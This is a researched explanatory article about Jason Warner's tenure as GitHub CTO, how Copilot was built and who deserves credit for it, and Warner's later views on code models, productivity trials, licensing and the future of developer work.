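# Jason Warner, GitHub Copilot and the road to poolside

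## What was Warner's job at GitHub while Copilot was being developed?

GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code and work on it together. It runs on Git, a free program that records every change to a set of files and who made it. Each project on GitHub is stored in a "repository", which contains its files and their full history. Other people can copy the repository, propose changes and discuss them. When the site had 1.7 million users, Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz's $100 million bet on developers* (2012) reported its nickname, "Facebook for geeks". In November 2021, GitHub (2021) reported more than 73 million developers.

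Jason Warner was GitHub's chief technology officer (CTO) while the company was developing Copilot, a tool that suggests code inside the programmer's editor. GitHub opened Copilot to a limited group as a technical preview on 29 June 2021 and began selling it in June 2022. The first version ran on Codex, a model that OpenAI had derived from its general language model GPT-3 and trained on public source code. In *Former GitHub CTO Jason Warner Raises $26 Million*, a report on poolside, the AI company Warner had just co-founded, Newcomer (2023) introduced him as the former CTO "whose team oversaw the creation of GitHub Copilot". How much his title shows about his part in Copilot depends on what a CTO did at GitHub in 2020 and 2021, and the job was unusual.

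Programmers had used code completion for decades before Copilot. This is software in the editor that proposes the next characters, lines or function, which the programmer accepts or rejects. Older tools mostly looked up their suggestions. When someone typed the name of an object and a dot, the editor listed the operations that the language allowed there. Copilot used a code model, which is a language model trained wholly or largely to read and write program code. Such a model learns to predict what text comes next, so it can continue a file that wasn't in its training data. A Copilot user could type a comment such as "return the number of days between two dates", get a whole function in reply, and accept it with one keypress. The function might be wrong, since the model predicted likely code without running it.

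GitHub presented Copilot as AI pair programming. In ordinary pair programming, two people share a screen. One types while the other reads along, suggests the next step and catches mistakes. Copilot took the second person's role, though in 2021 it only suggested the next step.

### From 800 people to 13

Warner joined GitHub in June 2017 as senior vice president of technology. He had previously run engineering at the cloud platform Heroku and, before that, worked on the desktop and phone versions of Ubuntu Linux at Canonical. Warner recalled in Cloudflare TV's *The CTO Show* (2023) that when he arrived, the chief executive was withdrawing from the business, and product, engineering, security and design all lacked heads. The 2023 broadcast was a rerun, and the conversation probably took place in mid-May 2021, about six weeks before the Copilot preview. Warner was the show's first guest, and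 the host promised another episode for the following Monday; a later guest, Rajiv Pant, appeared on Monday 24 May 2021, according to *Cloudflare TV* (2022).

GitHub's leadership page, in a copy from June 2018, put Warner in charge of engineering, product, product design and security. Warner's own lists are longer. In 2020 and 2021 he added support, data and infrastructure, plus business development and corporate development for a short period. In 2024, on the Penn State alumni podcast Dare to Disrupt, he added marketing and human resources, and said that finance and sales were the only functions he never ran. Some of these additions may have been brief stopgaps while the company had no working chief executive, so the 2018 page is the safer guide to his settled job. On either version, both the people who decided what GitHub built and the people who built it reported to Warner.

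Microsoft's purchase of GitHub in 2018 ended that arrangement. Warner has told the story of the sale several times, including in Changelog's *Leading GitHub to a $7.5 billion acquisition*. He gave the fullest version in 2021, in Screaming in the Cloud's *What GitHub Can Give to Microsoft with Jason Warner*, where he called himself the deal's "primary driver" from the inside. Before the sale, GitHub was developing GitHub Launch, a partnership between the large cloud companies that never reached the market. Launch gave Warner a reason to meet senior executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. He used GitHub's traffic data to show them how their clouds ranked against one another, and he watched how they reacted. Microsoft seemed to him the best fit, and a conversation with Nat Friedman, who became GitHub's chief executive after the sale, convinced him.

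This is Warner's own account of a deal that involved many people. Thomas Dohmke's biography, in a September 2020 copy of GitHub's *Our leadership* page, credits him with leading the same acquisition through the deal phase to its close. Both claims can be true, since Warner describes finding a buyer and the biography describes the transaction that followed.

Warner told Cloudflare TV that 800 of the about 1,000 people at GitHub reported to him and his contract contained a "single trigger". Such a clause usually lets an executive's shares vest on the sale alone, even if the executive then leaves. Microsoft, the new owner, could see that one man ran most of the company and had little financial reason to stay. Warner agreed to start passing duties to other people, and told Microsoft that he would enjoy running either engineering teams or very long experiments.

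The handover took more than a year. Shanku Niyogi joined in January 2019 and took charge of product. In May 2019, *Jason Warner, SVP of Technology at Github, Joins the Cypress.io Board* (Lanham, 2019) described Warner as leading engineering and security and did not mention product. He was CTO by 18 May 2020, the date Changelog's *Jason Warner* page gives for its interview. He probably changed roles around March 2020, because he said in the Cloudflare conversation that he had started the new group about 14 months earlier. By September 2020, Keith Ballinger headed engineering as senior vice president.

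Warner's job as CTO was smaller than his earlier one as senior vice president of technology. He explained in 2020 that "senior vice president of technology" had also meant CTO in GitHub's history, which is why he could say in 2024 that he joined as CTO and why others date his time in the post from 2017. This makes the two jobs easy to confuse. In 2020 and 2021, Niyogi and Ballinger directed GitHub's engineers and its product plans, while Warner ran the Office of the CTO, a group for long-range experiments that GitHub later renamed GitHub Next. The group had about 13 people in May 2021.

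### The Office of the CTO and its horizons

The best evidence from the time is a podcast interview, Modern CTO's *Jason Warner*. Warner mentions that basketball's conference finals are under way, which places the recording in the second half of September 2020, nine months before the Copilot preview. The biography printed above the transcript still lists him as responsible for product, engineering, support and security, but Warner says within the first few minutes that GitHub had hired people for all those functions. He now ran a small office modeled on those of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's CTO, and Mark Russinovich, the CTO of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure.

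Warner's comments about GitHub's new command-line tool, which lets programmers use the site by typing commands, show his distance from the ordinary product work. He said the tool came from a roadmap he had helped draw up in his old job, but its details had since changed, and his knowledge of the roadmap was starting to diverge from what the teams were doing.

Warner sorted GitHub's work into three horizons, based on how far away the result was and how often projects should succeed. Horizon 1 was the near-term roadmap, up to about 18 months out. Teams there should know what they are building and for whom, so almost nothing should fail. Horizon 2 ran from about one year to two and a half, and with some customer research about 80% of its projects should work. Horizon 3 was three or more years out and covered things that people at GitHub thought should exist but didn't yet know how to make. Warner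 expected about 80% of those projects to fail. The Office of the CTO worked only on Horizon 3.

These figures were rough expectations, and Warner gave no count of projects started or dropped. He concluded from them that an experiment was worth running only if success would bring a very large gain to the company or the industry, since a small improvement could not make up for four failures. He also concluded that a team had done its job if it showed that an idea was not worth pursuing, because it had spared everyone else the effort. He preferred to hire senior engineers who had already been through failed projects.

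Warner's example of a Horizon 3 success was the original GitHub Actions, a service that runs tasks automatically when something happens in a repository, such as testing a program each time someone changes it. He called it a speculative, long-term project that GitHub had incubated for some time. But Actions dates from before the Microsoft sale, when he also ran product and engineering and could assign the company's own teams to an idea. It therefore illustrates the type of work but provides little evidence of what his later office could do by itself.

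A better example comes from the Cloudflare conversation. The office spent three or four months rethinking GitHub's code search from scratch, wrote up the findings, put the experimental code in a repository and offered both to the product and engineering organisations. They took the project over, and Warner expected them to need another year or so to ship it. Until then, the office had handed over every project this way and kept none of its people on them. Warner also insisted that the group was not GitHub's "innovation center", and he wanted engineers from the rest of the company to rotate through it. The group was loosely structured, with a few "principals", each a recognised expert in one field, exploring an area with a handful of staff engineers. One principal covered data, and another covered code search and what Warner called "code intelligence", a phrase he did not explain.

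Warner mentioned another project without naming it. Nine people were working on it in May 2021, and it needed such specialised knowledge that perhaps five of them would move with it to the product side. Only the timing suggests that it might have been Copilot. Nothing else Warner said identifies it, and he and his host had agreed not to reveal secrets.

The Modern CTO interview of September 2020 does not mention AI-written code or any work with OpenAI. Warner did volunteer a view of where software tools were heading. He divided the field into ideation, coding (where Copilot would later fit), building and testing, and production, which means running finished software for its users. He expected much of the innovation of the next five years to be in production.

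Other interviews from his time as CTO follow the same pattern. In August 2020, Microsoft's venture fund M12 asked him which trends interested him for *Direct Line with Jason Warner, GitHub CTO* (Warner, 2020). He named new ways of building websites, Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and WebAssembly, a format for running fast programs in a browser. He was most excited about Codespaces, GitHub's editor in the browser. In the 2021 conversation about the sale, which Screaming in the Cloud reissued in 2024 as a *Summer Replay*, he listed what GitHub had launched since he joined, from Actions to security tools. The list included no AI tools, and Copilot doesn't come up elsewhere in the conversation.

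Little can be inferred from the silence, because GitHub had announced nothing and executives do not usually discuss a partner's unreleased model on a podcast. The interviews do show that Warner was not making a public case for AI-written code in 2020. Support for his later statements that he held such views from 2017 has to come from other sources.

In May 2021, Warner discussed how a CTO copes with subjects outside his own training, and used GitHub's machine learning group as his example. His background is in distributed systems (software spread over many machines), and he said he did not fully follow the group's work. He understood the inputs and outputs, and the part in between could stay "a black box" for the time being. That remark fits a sponsor of the research better than a designer of the model.

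Copilot fits these horizons poorly. Work that the office took up in 2020 was by definition not due in the product until about 2023, and in May 2021 Warner still gave a timeline of two and a half to three years. GitHub opened the Copilot preview within weeks of that conversation. Either Copilot moved far faster than Horizon 3 work was supposed to, or it had stopped being Horizon 3 work some time before the preview.

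### The departure in July 2021

Warner left for the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures almost as soon as the preview opened. The most precise date comes from Trusted Insight's *GitHub's CTO joins Redpoint as a partner* (2021), a short notice whose web address is dated 8 July 2021, nine days after the launch. Warner's own figures point to the same month. BestHub's summary of his interview on The Stack Overflow Podcast's *How a very average programmer became GitHub's CTO* reports that he measured GitHub's growth from May 2017, when it had at most 200,000 daily active users, to July 2021, when it had 7 million. July 2021 is therefore a sound date for the move, though his last working day may have been slightly earlier or later.

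Warner left GitHub before it turned the preview into a product. Friedman announced his own departure on 3 November 2021, and Dohmke succeeded him. When Copilot went on sale in June 2022, Warner had been an investor for about eleven months. According to the biography on AI Engineer's *Jason Warner* page, he helped bring Actions, Codespaces and Copilot "to market", but for Copilot that can only mean the work leading up to the preview.

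## How was Copilot built, and how much of it was Warner's doing?

Copilot began in mid-2020, when GitHub got early access to GPT-3, and reached the public about a year later. Almost everything known about that year comes from people who described it afterwards, mostly between 2022 and 2024. They largely agree on what happened but disagree about who started it, and most of them don't mention Warner.

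### The first trials

Before GPT-3, someone at GitHub would raise the idea of general code generation every six months or so, and the researchers always concluded that the models of the time couldn't do it. Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer at GitHub Next, recalled this in *Inside GitHub*, an article by GitHub (2023).

Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, saw GPT-3 in May 2020 and decided that GitHub had to build something with it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Nat Friedman*, that he contacted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at OpenAI, who said they were already trying GPT-3 and related models on code. Friedman gave this account at least two and a half years later, after ChatGPT had appeared.

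OpenAI's dates fit his story. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the Codex paper by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, says the training data was collected in May 2020. It came to 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. Ryan Salva, a vice president of product at GitHub, may have seen the same collection from GitHub's side. In Lenny's Podcast's *The role of AI in product development* (2022), he recalled that his infrastructure team noticed a flood of requests to copy repositories, feared an attack and traced the requests to OpenAI. GitHub then gave OpenAI a snapshot of public code that it had originally packaged for an archive in the Arctic. Salva gave no date, but if this was the May 2020 collection, OpenAI was preparing a code model before Friedman got in touch.

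Thomas Dohmke, who later succeeded Friedman, described the first trial in a 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. During a video call in June 2020, Oege de Moor, a researcher who had come to GitHub through an acquisition, typed requests into the model while his colleagues watched. The model could write correct JavaScript and Python syntax, which surprised Dohmke because nobody had given it the grammar of either language.

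The researchers then tested the model in two ways. They asked GitHub's senior engineers for short job-interview exercises, and they took Python functions from open-source projects, removed the contents and asked the model to fill them in. Ziegler remembered that the model solved about half the exercises at first and later more than 90%. According to Dohmke, in August 2020 it solved 92% of the exercises and 52% of the functions. He said it did worse on the functions because real functions usually come with vaguer descriptions than interview questions.

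That month, de Moor, Ziegler and others circulated an internal paper called "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?" In AI Engineer's *The AI Evolution* (2023), Mario Rodriguez, who took charge of Copilot that year, called the paper a catalyst for the product.

### From chatbot to grey text

The team's first prototype was a chatbot that answered programming questions. Friedman recalled that about a quarter of its answers were excellent and the rest useless, which made for good demonstrations but a poor product. Rodriguez said an early attempt to use the model in pull requests, where programmers propose and review changes, also went badly.

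Putting the model inside the editor worked better, but it took several attempts. In one version, the user pressed a key, waited, and chose from several suggestions for a whole function, which Salva remembered appearing in a side panel. Reading three unfamiliar blocks of code was hard work, and often none of them was right. Another version suggested single lines in the editor's usual drop-down menu. It was easier to use but could no longer write whole functions.

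Friedman credited an engineer, Alex Graveley, with the idea that combined the two. An editor can parse a program into a tree that shows which statements belong inside which blocks. From the cursor's position in the tree, Copilot could guess whether the user was starting a new block. If so, it requested the whole block from the model; otherwise, it requested one line. The suggestion appeared after the cursor in grey "ghost text", as in Gmail. Friedman said the experiments took four or five months.

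Ghost text also suited a model that was often wrong. As Dohmke explained in AI Engineer's *Copilots Everywhere* (2024), people already knew from email and word processors that a completion might not be what they meant, and they kept typing until a good one appeared.

This only worked if suggestions arrived quickly. Salva's team found that about 200 milliseconds was the right response time. In Syntax's *Supper Club × Matt Rothenberg and Idan Gazit on Github Next*, recorded in 2023, the guests recalled that some users never saw the suggestions because they kept typing while their text crossed the Atlantic and back. Friedman said the team needed a model small enough to be fast and large enough to be accurate. The largest Codex model in OpenAI's paper had 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. GitHub's 2023 article gives "upwards of 170 billion", which is about the size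 of GPT-3 and hard to reconcile with Friedman's account.

### How Copilot produced a suggestion

Eddie Aftandilian, who joined the Copilot team in March 2021, explained the process in SE Radio's *Eddie Aftandilian on GitHub Copilot* (2022). An extension in the editor collected text from around the cursor. In the simplest version, this was everything from the top of the file down to the cursor. GitHub sent this text as a prompt to Codex, which ran on Microsoft's servers because it was too large for a user's own computer. Codex predicted the next token (a word or part of a word), added it to the text and repeated this until it had a line or a block. The extension displayed the result in grey, and the user pressed Tab to accept it or kept typing to dismiss it.

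Much of GitHub's own engineering went into the prompt. Early versions sometimes suggested Python at the top of a C# file, because the prompt didn't identify the language. The team added a line naming the language, and about a month later found that the file's path worked better. A name like "connectiondatabase.py" identifies the language and suggests that the code deals with databases. Some months after that, Ziegler wrote a component that searched the user's other open files for text resembling the code near the cursor and copied it into the prompt. Users then accepted many more suggestions. GitHub's article doesn't date these changes, and some may have come after the preview.

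Since Copilot didn't run the code, GitHub warned preview users that a suggestion might not even compile.

### What the early numbers measured

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of programming problems they had written. For each problem, they gave the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, then ran its code against tests. The 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that it solved 46.8% with 10 attempts and 72.3% with 100.

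These scores estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If the model writes *n* answers to a problem and *c* of them pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. The fraction is the probability that all *k* chosen answers fail. The score for one attempt is closest to what a Copilot user experienced, since ghost text showed one suggestion at a time. But Copilot ran a separate production version of Codex, so even that score doesn't measure the product directly. Codex also improved quickly. *MultiPL-E* (2022) reports 45.9% at one attempt for a later version, but cautions that OpenAI might have trained it on the answers.

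GitHub published its own result on the preview's web page, *Your AI pair programmer*. It had again removed the bodies of Python functions from open-source projects, this time choosing functions with good tests. Copilot filled them in correctly 43% of the time on the first try and 57% of the time within ten tries. Codex had been trained on public code, so it may have seen some of the originals. The 43% is lower than the 52% Dohmke remembered from August 2020, although the model had improved since then. He didn't say how many tries his figure allowed. It may have been several, or the functions in the earlier test may have been easier.

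GitHub released Copilot to its own engineers in early 2021. *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021), a study of copied code, reports that nearly 300 employees used it in their daily work. Up to 7 May 2021, the Python users among them received 453,780 suggestions over 396 user weeks, or about 1,150 per person per week. The study found 41 cases of Copilot reciting distinctive code from its training data, about one for every ten weeks of use.

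The engineers liked it. Friedman recalled that more than 60% of those who installed Copilot were still using it 30 days later. Dohmke remembered a net promoter score of 72 or 73. People rate how likely they are to recommend a product from 0 to 10, and the score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. A score in the seventies is very high, though these engineers were judging their own company's product.

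On 29 June 2021, GitHub (2021) opened the technical preview with a post called *Introducing GitHub Copilot*. Soon afterwards, the team told Dohmke that Copilot was writing about 25% of the code in files where people had switched it on. He didn't believe it and asked them to check the data, which turned out to be right. He limited this figure to Python in the Sequoia interview but not in the AI Engineer interview. By 2022, GitHub reported that users accepted 26% of suggestions and that Copilot generated more than 27% of the code in their files on average, and up to 40% in Python. The 26% is a share of suggestions, the other percentages are shares of code, and none of them measures time saved.

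### Was there a version before the Microsoft deal?

Warner has dated Copilot's beginnings much earlier. He said on Dare to Disrupt in August 2024 that in the run-up to its 2018 sale, GitHub had several products in development, "including the very very very first version of GitHub copilot". He added that these products and a plan for adding AI to GitHub were "ultimately how we got acquired".

Microsoft announced its purchase of GitHub on 4 June 2018, two years before GPT-3 and about a year before it invested in OpenAI, so anything GitHub had then did not use the model behind Copilot. Ziegler recalled repeatedly rejecting code generation, which also makes an early working version unlikely, although he did not say when those discussions began. Earlier in the same interview, Warner seems to have placed Copilot after the acquisition, but the transcript is too poorly punctuated to be sure.

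He may have been thinking of other work on AI and code. GitHub's researchers were using machine learning to search code by meaning, and in 2019 they published CodeSearchNet, a large collection of functions paired with descriptions. But CodeSearchNet came out after the sale and was for finding existing code, while Copilot wrote new code. While Warner was at GitHub, he tried to buy Eiso Kant's code-completion company, so he was interested in such a product before Copilot. He could also have meant an internal experiment that nobody else has described, or just the idea.

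Dohmke, who worked on the purchase at Microsoft, partly supports the idea. When Sequoia's interviewers asked whether something like Copilot had been part of the original reasoning for the deal, he said the reasoning included "a little paragraph" about AI that was more of a moonshot. This shows that Microsoft had thought about AI at GitHub, but not that AI was a main reason for the purchase or that a prototype existed. The available sources don't make clear what Warner meant, and the product GitHub released in 2021 can be traced back only to 2020.

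### Who gets the credit

Warner's speaker biography for the ai-PULSE conference says he "directly led" Actions, Packages and Security, but "incubated" Copilot and code search. The host of Dare to Disrupt made the same distinction when introducing him, but in the interview itself Warner included Copilot in a list of products he went on to build.

Others have used "incubated" for Salva too, so the word doesn't show what any one person contributed. The host of Lenny's Podcast introduced Salva as the person who "incubated and launched" Copilot. Salva described his role more modestly. He said he had followed the researchers' work and advised them a little, and that his role grew once the prototype had shown promise and GitHub needed to turn it into a product.

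Hosts have given other people just as much credit for Copilot. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison called Friedman "the creator, the architect behind GitHub Copilot". The description of Conviction's podcast episode *What's Beyond GitHub Copilot* calls Graveley Copilot's principal engineer and chief architect. That title fits Friedman's account, in which he said he decided to build something with GPT-3 and approached OpenAI, and credited engineers with the prototypes.

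The sources most consistently describe de Moor as the leader. Dohmke said he was head of GitHub Next at the time. Alyss Noland, who ran the launch marketing, called him "the lead" in Developer Marketing Stories' *Launching GitHub Copilot*. She learned how to describe the product by listening to him pitch it to other teams. Noland thought de Moor came up with the name Copilot, but Dohmke credited "Alex", presumably Graveley, and said the name referred to Friedman's hobby of flying.

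Friedman, Dohmke and Salva did not mention Warner when they explained how Copilot began, and neither did the GitHub Next engineers in the 2023 article. Noland said an "executive sponsor" was in the project's chat channel about three months before the preview but did not name the person, who could have been Warner, Friedman or someone else. These accounts describe the choice of model, the interface design and the main product decisions in detail, so Warner's omission counts against the idea that he was responsible for them. He may still have contributed in other ways, since people who recall building a product often leave out the executive above them.

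The best evidence for Warner's role in Copilot is organisational. Salva said that Copilot's original team was GitHub Next, the later name for Warner's Office of the CTO. The office was about three months old when de Moor first typed requests into GPT-3. Because Warner expected most of its projects to fail, Copilot's builders had time to try a chatbot and several bad interfaces before they found a good one. Warner therefore looks like a sponsor of Copilot, an executive who gives a team people, time and protection. The evidence suggests that de Moor and Friedman directed the work, and that de Moor, Graveley, Ziegler and their colleagues built it with OpenAI.

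Warner may also have helped to plan Copilot's move out of the research group. The unnamed project he mentioned in May 2021 was due to take perhaps five of the group's people to the product side. Salva later said GitHub moved some of Copilot's researchers into a new product team for a limited time, and Dohmke remembered an early staff of about five. Noland said no earlier product had moved from GitHub Next to the product and engineering organisation in her time or that of anyone she had asked. Warner's unnamed project was therefore probably Copilot. If so, about six weeks before the preview he was deciding which researchers would move with it.

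## What did Copilot teach Warner about AI pair programming and code models?

Warner never ran Copilot as a paid product, and most of what he has said about its lessons comes from two interviews in August 2024, when he was building competing models at poolside. His few known comments from 2020 to 2022 are vaguer and sometimes suggest different lessons.

### What Warner said from 2020 to 2022

In August 2020, while GitHub's researchers were testing GPT-3 on interview exercises, Warner told M12 that anyone who wanted to make developers "superpowered and bionic" should start with VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. He didn't say what would give developers those abilities. Copilot later launched in VS Code. Warner also said that most ideas for developer tools only reduce friction, but that GitHub wanted to "totally upend the experience."

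Warner gave another interview, to Koetsier, in *CTO of GitHub Jason Warner*. It probably also dates from August 2020, because he mentions that four technology chief executives had appeared at a congressional hearing, held on 29 July, a couple of weeks earlier. Warner wanted bots to do the dull parts of code review, such as noticing missing tests or bad style, so that people could discuss what might break in production. He expected companies to spend the next 10 to 15 years fighting over talent. IT Visionaries' *The Time Is Now for Developers*, an undated summary of an interview from his time as CTO, lists creating more developers and improving their skills as a top priority, and in all of these comments people still write the code.

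Little is on record from the months around the preview. Warner's next known comment on Copilot came on the podcast Dev Interrupted, in an episode whose notice, *How a $725M VC Judges Your Engineering Team* (Warner, 2022), is dated 14 February 2022. He called Copilot "kind of the artificial intelligence code editor" and said incubating it had been a lot of fun. The host then asked which developments would define the next ten years. Warner named security and compliance, products that spread upwards from individual users, and American hardware manufacturing. For developers, he predicted more specialised jobs and a paralysing choice of tools, but he did not mention AI-written code in either answer.

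### From exoskeleton to time saved

Warner described the thinking behind Copilot more fully in Fellow's *Voices, Votes, and Vetos*. He was still a full-time investor when it was recorded, which dates it to before late May 2023. He said GitHub had long known that its data was a "goldmine" but had not known what to do with it. He recalled telling the board and executives that the data should somehow be used to put developers in an exoskeleton or an Iron Man suit.

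Warner credited Oege de Moor with a much more specific version of the idea. When de Moor joined the Office of the CTO as a founding member, Warner asked what he wanted to work on, and de Moor said he wanted to find a use for GitHub's data. By this account, the plan was de Moor's, and Warner contributed a metaphor and a team. Warner recalled that they hoped to multiply what developers could do at the keyboard by 10, 20 or 30. He didn't mention OpenAI or GPT-3, which Friedman and Dohmke put at the start of the story.

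An exoskeleton makes one person stronger, whereas GitHub's phrase "AI pair programmer" suggests a second person. Warner seems to have moved towards the second picture later, but with AI as the senior partner rather than the junior one, as Copilot had been in 2021. The headline of Pringle (2025), *Every young worker can have an 'infinitely patient, senior' leader*, attributes the quoted description to an "AI boss", apparently Warner, and says this helper will come from AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

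In August 2024, Warner described Copilot's value more simply, telling Dare to Disrupt that he had "always viewed this as mostly saving time". The first Copilot was "fancy code completion" and saved milliseconds or seconds. Models that people could talk to saved minutes or tens of minutes, and he expected agents, which carry out a task over many steps, to save much more.

The word "always" is hard to reconcile with his comments in August 2020, when he dismissed friction reduction as too small a goal. But the idea was certainly current at GitHub by the time Copilot launched. In its announcement, GitHub said Copilot would help people finish work faster, write tests, and explore unfamiliar programming interfaces without searching the web. A suggestion that replaces a web search can save minutes, even if it appears as ordinary code completion.

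As a hypothetical example, suppose a programmer sees 200 suggestions a day and accepts 50, each of which saves 12 seconds of typing, for a total of 10 minutes. If reading each of the 200 takes 1.5 seconds, reading them all takes 5 minutes, so the net gain is 5 minutes a day, or 25 minutes over a five-day week. One accepted mistake that takes half an hour to find would take more time than the suggestions saved that week.

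With chat, the same programmer might ask four questions a day, each saving 15 minutes of searching and needing 3 minutes of checking. The gain is now 48 minutes a day. An agent might take on a task that would take three hours by hand, while the programmer spends 40 minutes describing the task and reviewing the result. If the programmer has to throw away half of the agent's attempts, each attempt still saves 50 minutes on average. If fewer than about 22% of attempts succeed, the agent takes up more time than it saves.

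### Do the trials support it?

The best-known early trial favours Warner's claim. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could, and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of about 56%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 21% to 89%.

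The completion tool that Warner described as saving seconds saved an hour and a half here. But the task suited it, because a small web server is a standard exercise, nobody had to understand an existing program, and the programmers could use a set of tests to check whether they had finished. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or GitHub. Even so, the programmers with Copilot were only about 2.3 times as fast, far below the factor of 10 that Warner recalled.

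METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a harder test in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025). It followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on large projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models much more capable than the first Copilot.

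The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but with AI they took 19% longer. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its work. They already knew their projects well, so AI could add less to what they knew, and it often lacked information they had never written down. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. This is a reason not to rely on anyone's impression of time saved, including Warner's.

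Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were likely the tasks where it helped most.

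The trials therefore support a narrower claim than Warner's. Copilot saved a lot of time on a small, self-contained job in 2022, but more advanced tools slowed down experts working on familiar code in early 2025. The slowdown had probably disappeared by the end of that year.

### Who leads, the developer or the AI?

Warner told Dare to Disrupt that software would pass through several stages. At first, people wrote every line. Copilot began a stage in which the developer leads and AI assists. Next, the AI would lead and a developer would assist. The transcript garbles his name for the last stage, but he meant that almost anyone could direct the AI. He said the number of people able to create software would grow from 100 million to billions, mostly making simple programs.

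The last stage fits his earlier wish for more developers. In Riviera Partners' *Tech Icon Spotlight*, an undated interview, he said AI would let more people "express themselves" through software. In the other August 2024 interview, summarised in AI Native Dev's *GitHub CoPilot to Poolside* (2024), he was most impressed that someone who knew nothing about software could go from "a nothing to a something".

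Warner also expected "ephemeral" software, which an AI writes for one purpose and then discards. His example was an attack on a company's network. Today, a security system raises an alert, and a person reads it and changes the network's settings. Warner imagined an AI that writes a small piece of code to block the attack and deletes it afterwards. Nobody would have time to review the code before it ran. He compared such code to messages between computers, which the network doesn't keep once they have arrived.

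In August 2024, Warner thought developers were still in charge. He told AI Native Dev that models were good assistants but not yet autonomous junior developers, and he told Dare to Disrupt that autonomous software would arrive in "a couple of years".

That forecast has held up well for tasks with checkable answers. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks. They usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

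The AI can now lead this kind of work. But a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily save anyone 27 hours, since the model fails half the tasks of that length and someone may have to check which ones failed. METR's report also offers little evidence about Warner's last stage, because it measures the models' abilities without testing what amateurs can do with them.

### What the models needed

Warner's most firmly stated lesson about models was that scale works. He told AI Native Dev that "we owe OpenAI a debt of gratitude" for years of unfashionable work showing that models trained with more data and computing power could solve more complex problems. Copilot's history supports him, since GitHub's researchers had repeatedly considered and rejected general code generation until GPT-3 arrived.

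Warner called correctness the most important challenge. His rough impression was that AI-written code in 2024 was "maybe 80% correct". That might be good enough for single suggestions, because a programmer can reject the bad ones, but it is much worse for an agent. If a task takes ten steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the agent never corrects itself, it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time, compared with about 90% if each step has a 99% chance.

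Warner thought the models had to improve, the systems around them had to verify code faster, and the checks that companies run between writing code and releasing it had to move into the models. He pointed out that a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, can't overlook a misplaced comma the way someone reading an English sentence can.

Warner also noticed that answers got worse as a conversation grew, because the model drew in too much material, some of it irrelevant. This was a reasonable description of models in 2024, but agents can now complete tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, so the limit must have eased a great deal.

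Warner also thought models often lacked important information. He wanted them to have the "customer's context", meaning a company's own code, standards and ways of working. Copilot's engineers had learned the value of context on a small scale from their work on the prompt. Missing context may also explain part of METR's 2025 result, since the experts had knowledge of their projects that the AI lacked.

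### Licences and insecure code

One of two objections critics raised to Copilot in 2021 was that it wrote insecure code. While Copilot was still in preview, OnMSFT cited a study that found security issues in 40% of its code. The figure matches *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), in which Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios and examined 1,689 resulting programs. They chose scenarios prone to known, serious weaknesses, so the 40% applies to risky situations, not to everything Copilot wrote.

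The other objection concerned licences. Much public code may be reused only if the new program credits the original authors or comes with the same freedoms, and Copilot could reproduce code without its licence. The Free Software Foundation called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" in July 2021, and a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022. Friedman had publicly answered the objection on launch day, arguing that training on public data was fair use, a copyright exception in American law, and that the output belonged to the user.

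Warner does not appear to have answered either objection. On Fellow, he called GitHub's data a goldmine and discussed how to use it, but not whether its authors had agreed. On Dare to Disrupt, he was thankful that open source provided a "massive corpus of seed data" for poolside, again without mentioning licences.

Warner told M12 in 2020 that security and compliance kept him up at night, and that startups should never put them off. His later concern with correctness covers some of the security problem, but insecure code can compile, run and pass its tests, so a model has to be tested for security separately.

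### Jobs, bots and the "Terminator scenario"

Warner told Dare to Disrupt that developers would never go away, though their work would look "drastically different". But he said that the work of operating business software by clicking through someone else's screens "goes away". He thought developers who refused to use AI were already becoming obsolete, apart from a few in narrow specialities. He told AI Native Dev that developers might stop working with source code directly and spend more time on planning, but would still need to understand the fundamentals.

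This forecast covers what developers will do, but not how many of them companies will need. If AI doubles each developer's output, demand for software must also double for employment to avoid falling. Warner expected demand to grow enormously, but he didn't estimate by how much.

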